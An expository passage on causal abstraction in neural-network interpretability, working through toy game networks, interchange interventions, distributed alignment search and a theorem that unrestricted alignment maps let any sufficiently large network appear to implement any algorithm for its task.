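A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the other variables in turn. For the search in the game of left and right, the variables are the four inputs, the two scores (m1 for left and m2 for right) and the answer. A network is also a causal model, whose variables are its units and whose rules are set by its weights.

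An intervention overrides a variable with a chosen value and lets the rest of the system run normally. On the input 0111, the search finds m1 = 0 and m2 = 1 and answers "right". If we set m1 to 1, the scores tie and the answer becomes "left", even though the input is still 0111.

In a network, it is less obvious what value to write into a hidden unit, since the unit might never take the value we pick. An interchange intervention uses a value recorded during another run, as He and colleagues did with their parity networks. The source is the input that produced the recorded value, and the base is the input the network is running on when that value is written in.

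*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two, stores their sum at a particular location, and then adds the third. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the base's stored sum with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 when we run it on the base and overwrite the proposed location with its value from the source, and if the network and algorithm agree in this way for every other pair of inputs, then that location plays the role of the stored sum.

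### Writing a search as a causal model

Most searches contain a loop. They generate a candidate, score it, compare it with the best so far, and repeat. A plain layered network has no loops, so we have to unroll the search to compare the two, giving each round its own copy of the variables. For example, round 3 has its own candidate, score and best-so-far, which depend on the variables of round 2.

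*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) represents bubble sort as a causal model. Bubble sort passes along a list repeatedly and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. The model has a row of variables for each pass, including one for every comparison. It has infinitely many variables because the list can be any length.

They then simplify the model by leaving out the comparisons, so that each row follows directly from the row before. Next, they merge the rows and keep only the values the rows settle on, which gives a model that goes straight from the unsorted list to the sorted one. All of these are correct causal models of bubble sort, but they have different intermediate variables.

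One search can be written in several ways too. A search over three options might compare the first two and then compare the winner with the third, or it might score all three and pick the highest in a single step. A network could match one of these models but not the other. A model that contains only the inputs and the answer matches every network that answers correctly. So we can't test a claim that a network runs a search until someone specifies the search's intermediate variables.

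### What has to match

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

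for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left-hand side we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right-hand side we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two routes have to end in the same state.

For example, suppose the computing network gets the base 0111 and the source 1100. Its hidden state on the base is (0, 1). The first hidden unit is 1 on the source, so overwriting it gives (1, 1). The output is then 1 − 1 = 0, which means "left". Translated into the search's variables, this state is m1 = 1, m2 = 1, answer "left". Setting m1 to 1 directly in the search and running it on 0111 gives the same three values.

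Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that several definitions in this literature are versions of one consistency equation with this form. They also propose a stricter definition that requires each rule of the algorithm to match some part of the network. They leave open how often typical examples would meet it.

An exact transformation could still involve very strange translations, so researchers usually require a stricter relation called constructive abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. A rule for each group maps the states of its units to values of the variable. The comparison ignores any units outside these groups.

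Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example in which the variable represents whether two inputs, x1 and x2, match. The group consists of two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Both are 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so the variable is "yes" when the two units are equal.

This resembles Chalmers's requirement that a system have a separate part for each value in the list, but the parts don't have to occupy separate regions of space. It also limits the freedom that made Putnam's construction easy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that in an interchange experiment, the choice of groups settles the rest of the mapping. A group's state on a given input has to count as the value the algorithm's variable takes on that input. If a group is in the same state on two inputs for which the variable has different values, the proposed match fails.

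### Scoring the three networks

An exact match is all or nothing, and large trained networks rarely achieve one. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If there are N possible inputs and each intervention uses one source, there are N² pairs of base and source, and

accuracy = (number of pairs on which the outputs match) / N².

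The game has 16 inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs. We replace only m1, so the algorithm uses m1 from the source and m2 from the base. It outputs "right" exactly when the source has m1 = 0 and the base has m2 = 1.

| Base | Source | Pairs | Answer without a swap | Correct answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any of the 12 inputs with m2 = 0 | any of the 16 inputs | 192 | left | left |
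| 0011, 0111 or 1011 | any of the 12 inputs with m1 = 0 | 36 | right | right |
| 0011, 0111 or 1011 | any of the 4 inputs with m1 = 1 | 12 | right | left |
| 1111 | any of the 4 inputs with m1 = 1 | 4 | left | left |
| 1111 | any of the 12 inputs with m1 = 0 | 12 | left | right |

The swap should change the answer in only 24 pairs, those in the third and fifth rows. If an experimenter makes no intervention and just records the network's answer to the base, it will match the algorithm's answer after the swap in 192 + 36 + 4 = 232 of the 256 pairs, or 90.6%. This is true of any network that plays the game correctly, whatever happens inside it, so a score of 90% on this task is no evidence that a network computes m1.

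**The computing network** matches the algorithm in all 256 cases when we overwrite its first hidden unit with its value from the source input. The network then computes the base's m2 minus the source's m1, which is positive exactly when the algorithm answers "right".

The copying network also scores 256 if its first two copied units stand for m1. After the swap, the copying layer holds the source's v1 and v2 and the base's v3 and v4. The later layers process this like any other input and look up the correct answer. But the two units have four possible states and m1 has only two values, so the mapping itself takes the minimum, counting 11 as 1 and 00, 01 and 10 as 0.

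The score is also unimpressive because we could have predicted it without doing the experiment. Overwriting the two copies has the same effect as changing the first two inputs, and we already knew that the network answers all sixteen inputs correctly.

The table network can't score 100%, whichever of its sixteen hidden units we group together. Suppose we swap the group between the inputs 0011 and 1100 in both directions. After the swap, the algorithm returns "left" both times, since the scores tie at 1 in one case and at 0 in the other. The network's outputs on the two inputs were 1 and 0 before the swap. Because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, exchanging values between the two hidden states doesn't change the sum of the two outputs, which is still 1. At least one output must therefore be positive, so the network gives "right" at least once.

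In the table network, only the units for 0011, 0111 and 1011 have nonzero weights to the output. Swapping a group that contains none of them doesn't change the output, so the score is 232. The four units that a probe could use to read m1 form such a group.

At the other extreme, if the group is the whole layer, the network gives the answer for the source, whatever the base is. It wrongly answers "right" when the source is one of the three "right" inputs and the base has m2 = 0, which happens in 3 × 12 = 36 pairs. It wrongly answers "left" when both of the source's scores are 0 and the base has m2 = 1, which happens in 9 × 4 = 36 pairs. The network is therefore correct on 256 − 72 = 184 pairs. In general, a group that contains k of the three units gives 24 + 19k − k² wrong answers.

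| What we overwrite | Matches out of 256 | Matches among the 24 pairs where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in any of the networks | 232 (90.6%) | 0 |
| Computing network, first hidden unit | 256 (100%) | 24 |
| Copying network, first two copied units | 256 (100%) | 24 |
| Table network, none of the three "right" units | 232 (90.6%) | 0 |
| Table network, one of the three | 214 (83.6%) | 5 |
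| Table network, two of the three | 198 (77.3%) | 10 |
| Table network, all three | 184 (71.9%) | 15 |

So overwriting the best group in the table network does no better than leaving the network alone. The last column is useful because the unaltered network scores zero there, but it isn't enough by itself. Overwriting all three "right" units gives the correct answer in 15 of the 24 pairs where the answer should change, but it makes the answer wrong in 63 of the 232 pairs where it should stay the same.

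The choice of pairs also matters because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note, interchange intervention accuracy is just the network's ordinary accuracy on the task if the base and the source are always the same input. A full test of the search would also replace m2, and then replace both scores at once, each from a different source. Replacing both involves 16³ = 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources.

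### Re-describing the hidden state

Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of units, and trained networks often spread one value over many units that also help to carry other values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

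h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The network's hidden state (h1, h2) is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

The algorithm in this example stores each input and then combines them. We can test whether h1 holds the first input by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first input with 1 should make the answer "true". On the base, h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94. On the source, h1 is 0.60. Overwriting the base value of h1 with the source value gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too small, so the network outputs "false" and fails the test.

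If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees before making the swap, its two coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. We replace the first, rotate the result forward again, and let the network continue. The network now outputs "true", and it passes the test for every other pair as well. The first experiment failed on this same network because the experimenter looked for the stored input in a single unit.

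This kind of re-description is called a translation. It must be reversible, so every state in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one state in the old ones. An algorithm is an "abstraction under translation" of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation.

In this example we knew the angle. For a trained network nobody does, and a layer may have hundreds of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find a suitable rotation by training. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates that each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. They then prepare a list of base and source inputs, with the answer the algorithm gives after each swap. For each pair, the method does the following:

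1. It runs the network on both inputs and records the two hidden states.
2. It multiplies each hidden state by a matrix R, which rotates it.
3. It copies the chosen coordinates from the rotated source state into the rotated base state.
4. It rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network.
5. It compares the output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts R slightly to reduce the error.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and only R changes. After training, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy with the final R.

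*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a modified version of the procedure that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalizes the method from rotations to any learnable reversible function, called an alignment map. Training can fit R to the particular pairs it uses, so it is important to test R on new pairs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trained each rotation on 10,000 interventions and measured its accuracy on held-out ones.

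Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With a learned rotation of the first hidden layer, the network's accuracy under this algorithm reached 100%. Without a rotation, a search through groups of neighboring units in that layer reached at most 60%.

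They also tested a rival algorithm that solves the task equally well but stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the final step. Its best score was 55%, compared with about 50% for chance. That contrast is good evidence that the network compares the objects within each pair at an early stage. However, the published scores were measured on the same interventions used to train the rotations, which probably inflates all of them.

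To check whether the method could produce a high score for a network that had learned nothing, they applied it to untrained networks with random weights. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input. They take these results as a sign that the method can't construct entirely new behavior out of random structure, but the rise also means that a high score is weaker evidence when the layer is very large.

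Their other experiment used BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second ("taxi" implies "car"), checks for a negation, and reverses the verdict if it finds one. One layer of BERT scored 100%.

They then applied a second rotation to the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the two words. It split those coordinates into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so the layer apparently stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed their relation. Likewise, in the copying network, the units that stand for m1 are really v1 and v2. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the same check scored about 51%, so the researchers could not recover the first object from the coordinates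 that encoded whether the pair matched.

With this second step, the test can distinguish a stored result from the values needed to compute it. In the copying network, we can overwrite the copy of v1 alone, and the network will respond correctly to the new v1. The computing network's first hidden unit has no separate copy of v1 to overwrite, since it holds 0 for three different combinations of v1 and v2.

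A rotation would not help the table network. The argument about 0011 and 1100 relies only on the fact that swapping parts of two hidden states leaves their sum unchanged, which is still true after a rotation.

### A circuit that passes only after a translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these ideas to define implementation. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under a translation from some permitted class. The class might contain only rotations, or all linear functions, or every reversible function. They use two small circuits to show how much depends on which class is permitted.

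The circuit M is the algorithm for comparing pairs. Its inputs, a1 to a4, are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if a1 and a2 match, and B2 is 1 if a3 and a4 match. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 match.

The circuit M* computes the same outputs differently. D1 is 1 if a1 and a2 match, just like B1, but nothing in the circuit uses D1's value. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2.

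Without a translation, M* fails the test. Changing B1 in the circuit M always changes the output, while changing D1 in M* never does.

The translation renames D1 as B1. It then sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 match, and to 0 otherwise. The translation is reversible, because D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 match. It is nonlinear, so it isn't a rotation.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. In M, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the output is 0. In M*, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, which translates into B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, matching M. Now set B1 to 0. In M, B1 and B2 are now equal, so the output becomes 1. In M*, we change the translated state to B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, then translate back, which gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. C copies D2, so the output is also 1. The two models agree in this way for every input and every intervention on B1 and B2, so M is an abstraction of M* under this translation.

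It is odd to say that M* compared B1 with B2 during that experiment, because the comparison happened when we translated the state back into D1 and D2. M* then only copied the result. In M* itself, setting B1 to 0 means fixing D1 at 0 and rewiring D2 so that it no longer depends on a1 and a2 and instead indicates whether a3 and a4 differ.

Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the widely held intuition that a system like M* does not really implement M, but they are inclined to say that it does, because an experimenter can use the translation to work out how to produce every effect that M predicts. They think the intuition is about explanation, and that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. Anyone who wants to exclude M* has to restrict which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in 2025 that if every reversible function is allowed, then under mild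 assumptions any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

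## Can any network be mapped onto a search algorithm?

When we overwrote groups of units in the table network, the best score for m1 was 232 out of 256, no better than leaving the network unchanged. Rotating the hidden layer first could not raise the score to 256, but a different kind of re-description easily does.

Each of the sixteen inputs produces a different state in the hidden layer. We can give each state a two-part name, made of the outcomes on the left and the outcomes on the right. The state for 0111 becomes (01, 11), and the state for 1100 becomes (11, 00). To replace m1, we replace the first part of the base's name with the first part of the source's name. With 0111 as the base and 1100 as the source, this gives (11, 11), the name of the state for 1111. The stored answer for that state is "left", and the search also answers "left" when both scores are 1.

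The swap always produces the name of a real input that has the source's outcomes on the left and the base's on the right. The table holds the correct answer for every real input, so the swap works for all 256 pairs. Replacing m2, or both scores at once, works for the same reason.

This renaming isn't a rotation, because swapping parts of two hidden states after a rotation leaves their sum unchanged. Here, swapping the left-hand parts of 0011 and 1100 gives the hidden states for 1111 and 0000, in which different units are on than in the original two, so the sum changes.

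A definition of implementation that allows every reversible function allows this renaming, even though the renaming may perform most of the computation. It turns the number of a table entry back into four outcomes, which makes the table network look like the copying network.

### Five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a network's task is an abstraction of that network under some alignment map. The algorithm and the network match under every interchange intervention, including those that replace several variables and those whose source run itself included an intervention. The map can't re-describe the input or the output, so the input numbers must stand for the algorithm's inputs, and the network's highest-ranked answer must be the algorithm's answer.

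The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could write them in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. Sentences qualify, and so do digital images. Inputs that can be any real numbers don't, although a computer can store only finitely many numbers.
2. Every hidden layer is injective. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
3. Every layer is strictly output-surjective. For each possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer without a tie. No input has to produce that state.
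4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables gets a coordinate of its own, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

The table network meets all five assumptions, but the computing network doesn't. Nine inputs share the state (0, 0), and the two scores would take up both of its units, leaving none free. It still implements the search, because the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

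Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy the injectivity assumption with probability 1 while their weights are still random. This holds even though ReLU turns every negative total into zero. Two different inputs would reach the same hidden state only if a weight took one exact value out of a continuous range, which has probability zero. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could still make two states coincide on a real computer. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats injectivity as a property of transformers in general.

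The third assumption can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, because some words may not be the top prediction for any hidden state. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens. A researcher can meet the fifth assumption, even though hardly any network is free of mistakes, by restricting the task to inputs that the network gets right or by picking an algorithm that makes the same mistakes. The fourth assumption matters most for search, because if each round of a search depends on the round before, fifty rounds need at least fifty layers, however wide the layers are.

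### How the proof works

In the game, every combination of left and right outcomes is a real input, so the pair names never had to cover a hidden state that the network doesn't produce by itself. Most algorithms don't have a real input for every combination of their variables.

An odd procedure for the same game, which we can call the friendly search, assumes that a friend will pick the better outcome on your chosen side. It scores left at M1 = max(v1, v2) and right at M2 = max(v3, v4), and provisionally picks right if M2 is greater than M1. This provisional choice is wrong on four inputs: 0001, 0010, 0111 and 1011. The procedure ends by checking the input against a list of those four and reversing its choice if it finds a match, so its final answer is correct on all sixteen inputs.

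With 0011 as the base and 0100 as the source, minimax scores the source's left side at m1 = 0, so replacing m1 should leave the answer as "right". The friendly search scores it at M1 = 1, so replacing M1 should change the answer to "left". The pair names lead to the state for 0111 and the answer "right", which matches minimax but not the friendly search.

The method of the proof gives a re-description that does match the friendly search. For the table network it goes like this:

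1. Number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so that 0011 is 3 and 0100 is 4. Re-describe the state for each input as a list that repeats its number sixteen times. The state for 0011 becomes (3, 3, 3, …), and the state for 0100 becomes (4, 4, 4, …). Any single coordinate now identifies the input.
2. Assign the first coordinate to M1 and the second to M2, and leave the others free. Replacing M1 turns (3, 3, 3, …) into (4, 3, 3, …).
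3. Work out the algorithm's answer. The first coordinate shows that M1 comes from 0100, so it is 1. The second shows that M2 comes from 0011, so it is also 1. The others show that the base is 0011, which isn't on the list of exceptions. The answer is "left".
4. Choose the hidden state that (4, 3, 3, …) translates back into. No input produces this list, so any unused hidden state will do, as long as the network answers "left" from there. One such state has the unit for 0000 at 2 and every other unit at 0.

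If we replace M1 and M2 with values from two different sources, there are 16³ = 4,096 possible lists, but real inputs produce only 16 of them. Each of the other 4,080 needs its own spare hidden state. The proof needs output-surjectivity here because the network must have a hidden state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm gives for an impossible combination of values.

The mapping also requires enough suitable hidden states. Because no other answer ties with the network's answer, a small enough change in the hidden state doesn't alter it. Each suitable state is therefore surrounded by uncountably many others. Even a language model with infinitely many possible inputs yields only countably many lists, so there are always enough states.

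In a deeper network, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer. The free coordinates hold a complete record of the run so far, and injectivity preserves that record in the next layer. The last step extends the map to the remaining hidden states so that it is reversible everywhere. The proof does not require neighboring hidden states to have neighboring descriptions.

For minimax, step 4 would instead send (4, 3, 3, …) to a state that gives "right", such as one with the unit for 0011 at 2. So the table network passes the test for both minimax and the friendly search, even though this swap should have different results in the two algorithms. It can pass both because "replace the score of left" means writing a different hidden state into the network in each experiment.

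### The network's own input memory

An injective layer is the kind of input memory that Chalmers described. The spare hidden states resemble his dial, which also provides states that ordinary runs never reach.

The parallel no longer holds when the algorithm has separate parts. The theorem satisfies a version of Chalmers's requirement that each value have its own part, because the alignment map creates the parts. An experimenter can change one coordinate of the new description without changing the others, but no coordinate has to correspond to a unit or region of the network.

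In the proof, every coordinate identifies the whole hidden state, much as every part of Chalmers's enormous systems recorded all the others. But a real number has unlimited digits, so each coordinate can hold this information without making the system larger. A computer limits the digits, but sixteen 32-bit units still have 2^512 possible states.

A memory of the input may have no effect on the output, like a notebook that records the inputs to a device that always outputs zero. In a layered network, the later layers receive only the hidden state, so this memory lies on the only path from input to output. Injectivity alone would let us read the values of the algorithm's variables from the hidden state, as a probe does. To show that changing those values changes the output as it would in the algorithm, the proof must also use how the later layers respond to hidden states.

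### Trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. They compared three kinds. The first selects the best group of units without changing them. The second rotates the layer, as in distributed alignment search. The third is a small neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output, and it can transform the layer nonlinearly.

The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of sixteen units. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that compares both pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher might conclude from this that the network makes the comparisons early and that their results are hard to find later. With ten-layer nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly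 perfect in all three layers.

The most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Chance on this task is about 50%.

Another experiment used networks in which the researchers had chosen where certain values would be stored. The input was three pairs of objects, and the right answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "true" if either check succeeds. A second algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers "true" if both checks succeed.

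The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's two intermediate values in its second layer, and a second network to hold the rival algorithm's. With rotations, each network scored about 100% for its own algorithm in that layer, but the first scored only about 75% for the rival and the second only about 65% for the first algorithm. With nonlinear maps, these differences almost completely disappeared. This seems the most damaging result, because the networks were known to differ and the more powerful maps hid the difference.

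The largest experiments used Pythia, a family of language models. Given a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses a name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear the second time in the same order or in reverse. Changing the variable's value should switch the name.

The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and only the two larger ones learned the task. The researchers trained each map for two passes over a million interventions at the model's middle layer. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smaller models after training, even though those models hadn't learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training may have moved those models' hidden states closer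 together, making the information in them harder to extract.

The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored close to 100% at every stage, even before training began. The score with rotations followed the model's own accuracy more closely, but was sometimes higher.

### A perfect score for a network that fails

A network can score 100% for a task it can't do. Suppose we reverse every stored answer in the table network, so that it gets all sixteen inputs wrong. We can still use the numbered lists. When the source and the base are different inputs, the swap gives a list that no input produces, and we send that list to a spare state that gives the search's answer. The network then matches the search on 240 of the 256 pairs.

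In the remaining 16 pairs, the source and the base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. The map translates the list back into the original hidden state, and the network gives its usual wrong answer. If the test leaves out those 16 pairs, a network that is always wrong scores 100%.

For this to happen in an untrained language model, its hidden states must differ according to the names and their order, and some hidden states must lead to each name. The map can then learn to connect the two. The fifth assumption excludes these cases from the theorem, since an abstraction must also match the network without interventions. The untrained models' perfect scores therefore expose a weakness in interchange intervention accuracy, and don't show that the models implement the algorithm even on the loosest definition. Running the network without a swap reveals the problem in these models, but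 not in the original table network, which gives the right answers.

### Where the maps failed

On the task with two pairs of objects, the rival algorithm that copies the first object scored only about 50% with all three kinds of map.

Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause. They ran 1,280,000 random inputs through the network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state, so the network seemed to be injective or close to it. But the map couldn't fit its own training data, where it never scored above 55%. When they reduced the training set from 1,280,000 interventions to 1,000, the map scored over 99% on those. They conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for a function as complicated as the one in the proof.

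The distances between hidden states suggest why this algorithm was so hard. In the third layer, the closest hidden states were about 0.0003 apart for inputs in which the same pairs matched and 0.015 apart for inputs in which different pairs matched, about 45 times as far. For the inputs themselves, the ratio was only about 2. The network had given inputs that it treats alike very similar hidden states, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object.

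The mapping also failed on new names for one untrained model. In the main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences differed from the training sentences but could contain the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they couldn't find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100%, and rotations did reasonably well. It seems that the map for the untrained model had learned what to do with particular names, while the trained model processed new names in the same way as old ones.

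The researchers didn't always find a good map for trained models either. They repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but they found no good map for it, and they suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

Sutter and colleagues describe the construction in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It requires perfect information about the hidden states and about how the later layers respond to them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard also stress how difficult the maps were to find, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but in most of the other experiments, reversible networks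 scored close to 100% on interventions they hadn't trained on.

The difficulty of finding a map is not a good defense of the definition, because if implementation requires only that a suitable map exists, it doesn't matter whether anyone can learn it. We also wrote one down for the table network in a few lines. The difficulty matters more for the method. A researcher who trains a nonlinear map and tests it on familiar names can get a perfect score from an untrained model, but would probably notice that something was wrong when testing it on new names.

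### Theorems about internal models

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. They also point out that similar results often get a warmer welcome. Examples include Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and related theorems that other researchers proved in 2024. According to these theorems, an agent that behaves successfully must contain a corresponding internal structure. People tend to present them as good news because they narrow down what a competent agent can be like inside, but they also put no restriction on the mapping between the structure and the agent.

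One could read the new theorem in the same spirit. For any algorithm that solves the task, the proof gives a way to control the network. It specifies which hidden states to write into the network so that its output changes as if we had changed the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard were inclined to count the circuit M* as an implementation of M for the same reason.

The comparison is fair, but the new theorem is less informative. A theorem that every good regulator must contain a model rules out good regulators without one. The new theorem attributes every algorithm for a task to the same network, as long as the algorithm fits, so it can't show which of them the network follows. In the proof, competent behavior only ensures that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes. The rest follows from injectivity and the spare states.

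The recipe also requires someone to run the algorithm beforehand. In step 4 we couldn't choose a hidden state for (4, 3, 3, …) until we had worked out that the answer was "left". Copeland made the same objection to Putnam's argument about the rock.

### Minimax, friendly search or lookup

Suppose a researcher claims that a chess network runs a search, and supports this with an alignment map that scores 100%. If the map could be any reversible function, the score is no evidence of search, because under the five assumptions an equally good map exists for a procedure that looks up the same moves in a table. For the same reason, a critic can't refute the claim by producing a perfect map for the lookup procedure.

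Even if we knew that a network runs some search, we still wouldn't know what it searches for. The table network implements both minimax, which assumes that the other player works against you, and the friendly search, which assumes that the other player helps. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, unrestricted maps would let a network that always heads for doors also implement a search for red objects, as long as that search ends with a step that corrects its choice wherever the two goals conflict.

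The theorem still leaves some claims open to refutation. If a search gives different answers from the network, the network doesn't implement it. A search that needs fifty steps in a row doesn't fit into ten layers, though merging several steps into one might make it fit.

Lost information can also rule out an algorithm. In the computing network, the inputs 0000 and 0100 both produce the hidden state (0, 0). The friendly search gives them different values of M1, so with 0011 as the base, one source should lead to "right" and the other to "left". No re-description can produce this difference, because the experimenter copies the same values from both sources. The computing network implements minimax, but it doesn't implement the friendly search even if we allow every reversible map.

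That argument works because the computing network discards information that the friendly search needs. If transformers are injective, none of their layers discards information, so researchers can't use this kind of evidence for language models. A researcher would have to restrict which maps are allowed before claiming that a language model runs one algorithm that fits its layers rather than another that gives the same answers.

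## How much work may the mapping do?

When the table network matched the friendly search, the mapping did nearly all the computing. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have suggested limits on which mappings a definition of implementation should allow. The mapping might have to be linear, use single neurons, be short, require little computation, or group only states that carry the same information.

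We should justify the limit we choose on grounds other than which networks it counts as searching. If we adopt a limit because it excludes the table network, we can't then use it as evidence that the table network doesn't search.

### Linear maps

A linear map replaces the numbers in a hidden state with weighted sums of them. Rotations are linear maps that leave all distances unchanged. The main reason to prefer linear maps is that a network's units also begin by computing weighted sums. If a score lies along one direction in the hidden state, a unit in the next layer can extract it in a single step. But if extracting the score takes a complicated formula, the network would need several more layers before it could use the score.

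The evidence that networks store values along directions is mixed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues note that rotations find grammatical gender and number in a Pythia model, with strong effects on its output. They also cite a growing number of counterexamples, including recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly and language models that add numbers using trigonometry. If a number is stored as an angle on a circle, a linear map could find the plane containing the circle, but no single direction in that plane gives the number.

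The argument about unchanged sums, which ruled out every rotation for the table network, holds for every linear map, so allowing all linear maps instead of only rotations doesn't help. But the argument also relied on the network storing 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". Only the sign of the output matters, so the table could store −7 for "left" instead and still be a lookup table that gives the same answers.

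Now take two weighted sums of the sixteen hidden units, y1 and y2, with these weights:

| Scores (m1, m2) for the unit's pattern | Number of units | Weight in y1 | Weight in y2 | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | −10 | 3 | −7 |

The two weights in each row add up to the stored answer, so the output equals y1 + y2. If we take y1 from the source and y2 from the base, the total is positive only when y1 is 0 and y2 is 1 or 3. That means m1 is 0 in the source and m2 is 1 in the base, which is the only case in which the search returns "right". The two lists of weights are at right angles, since multiplying them unit by unit and summing gives 3 × 10 − 30 = 0. A rotation can therefore use them as two of its coordinates once they are rescaled. With these stored numbers, the table network matches minimax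 under every interchange intervention on either score or on both.

Requiring the mapping to be linear does rule out the friendly search in the table network, whatever numbers the network stores. After a linear swap, the output is the sum of one amount that depends on the source and another that depends on the base. With 0011 as the base, the friendly search's answer is "right" for the source 0000 and "left" for the source 0100, so 0000 must contribute more toward "right" than 0100 does. With 0001 as the base, which is on the list of exceptions, the answers are reversed, so 0100 would have to contribute more, which contradicts the first case.

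Allowing only linear maps can rule out a wrong objective, which matters if we want to know what a search is for. But it doesn't reliably separate a search from a lookup table, because the computing and copying networks both still pass, since neither needed a re-description.

### Variables that the network doesn't use

Linear maps can also find variables that don't affect a network's behavior. Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, a choice controlled by a direction in one of its layers. They then add a neuron to that layer that holds −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The new neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

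An example with invented values shows what a rotation can do. Suppose that positive values along the number direction produce "are", and that "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have the value −0.5. Writing gender first, the two hidden states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). We can re-describe each state by the sum of its two numbers and by number minus gender, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and changes the scale. The man's state becomes (−1.5, 0.5) and the woman's becomes (0.5, −1.5). Copying the woman's first coordinate into the man's state gives (0.5, 0.5). In the original coordinates, this is a gender of 0 and a number of 0.5. Because the number value is now positive, the model writes "The man next to the counter are".

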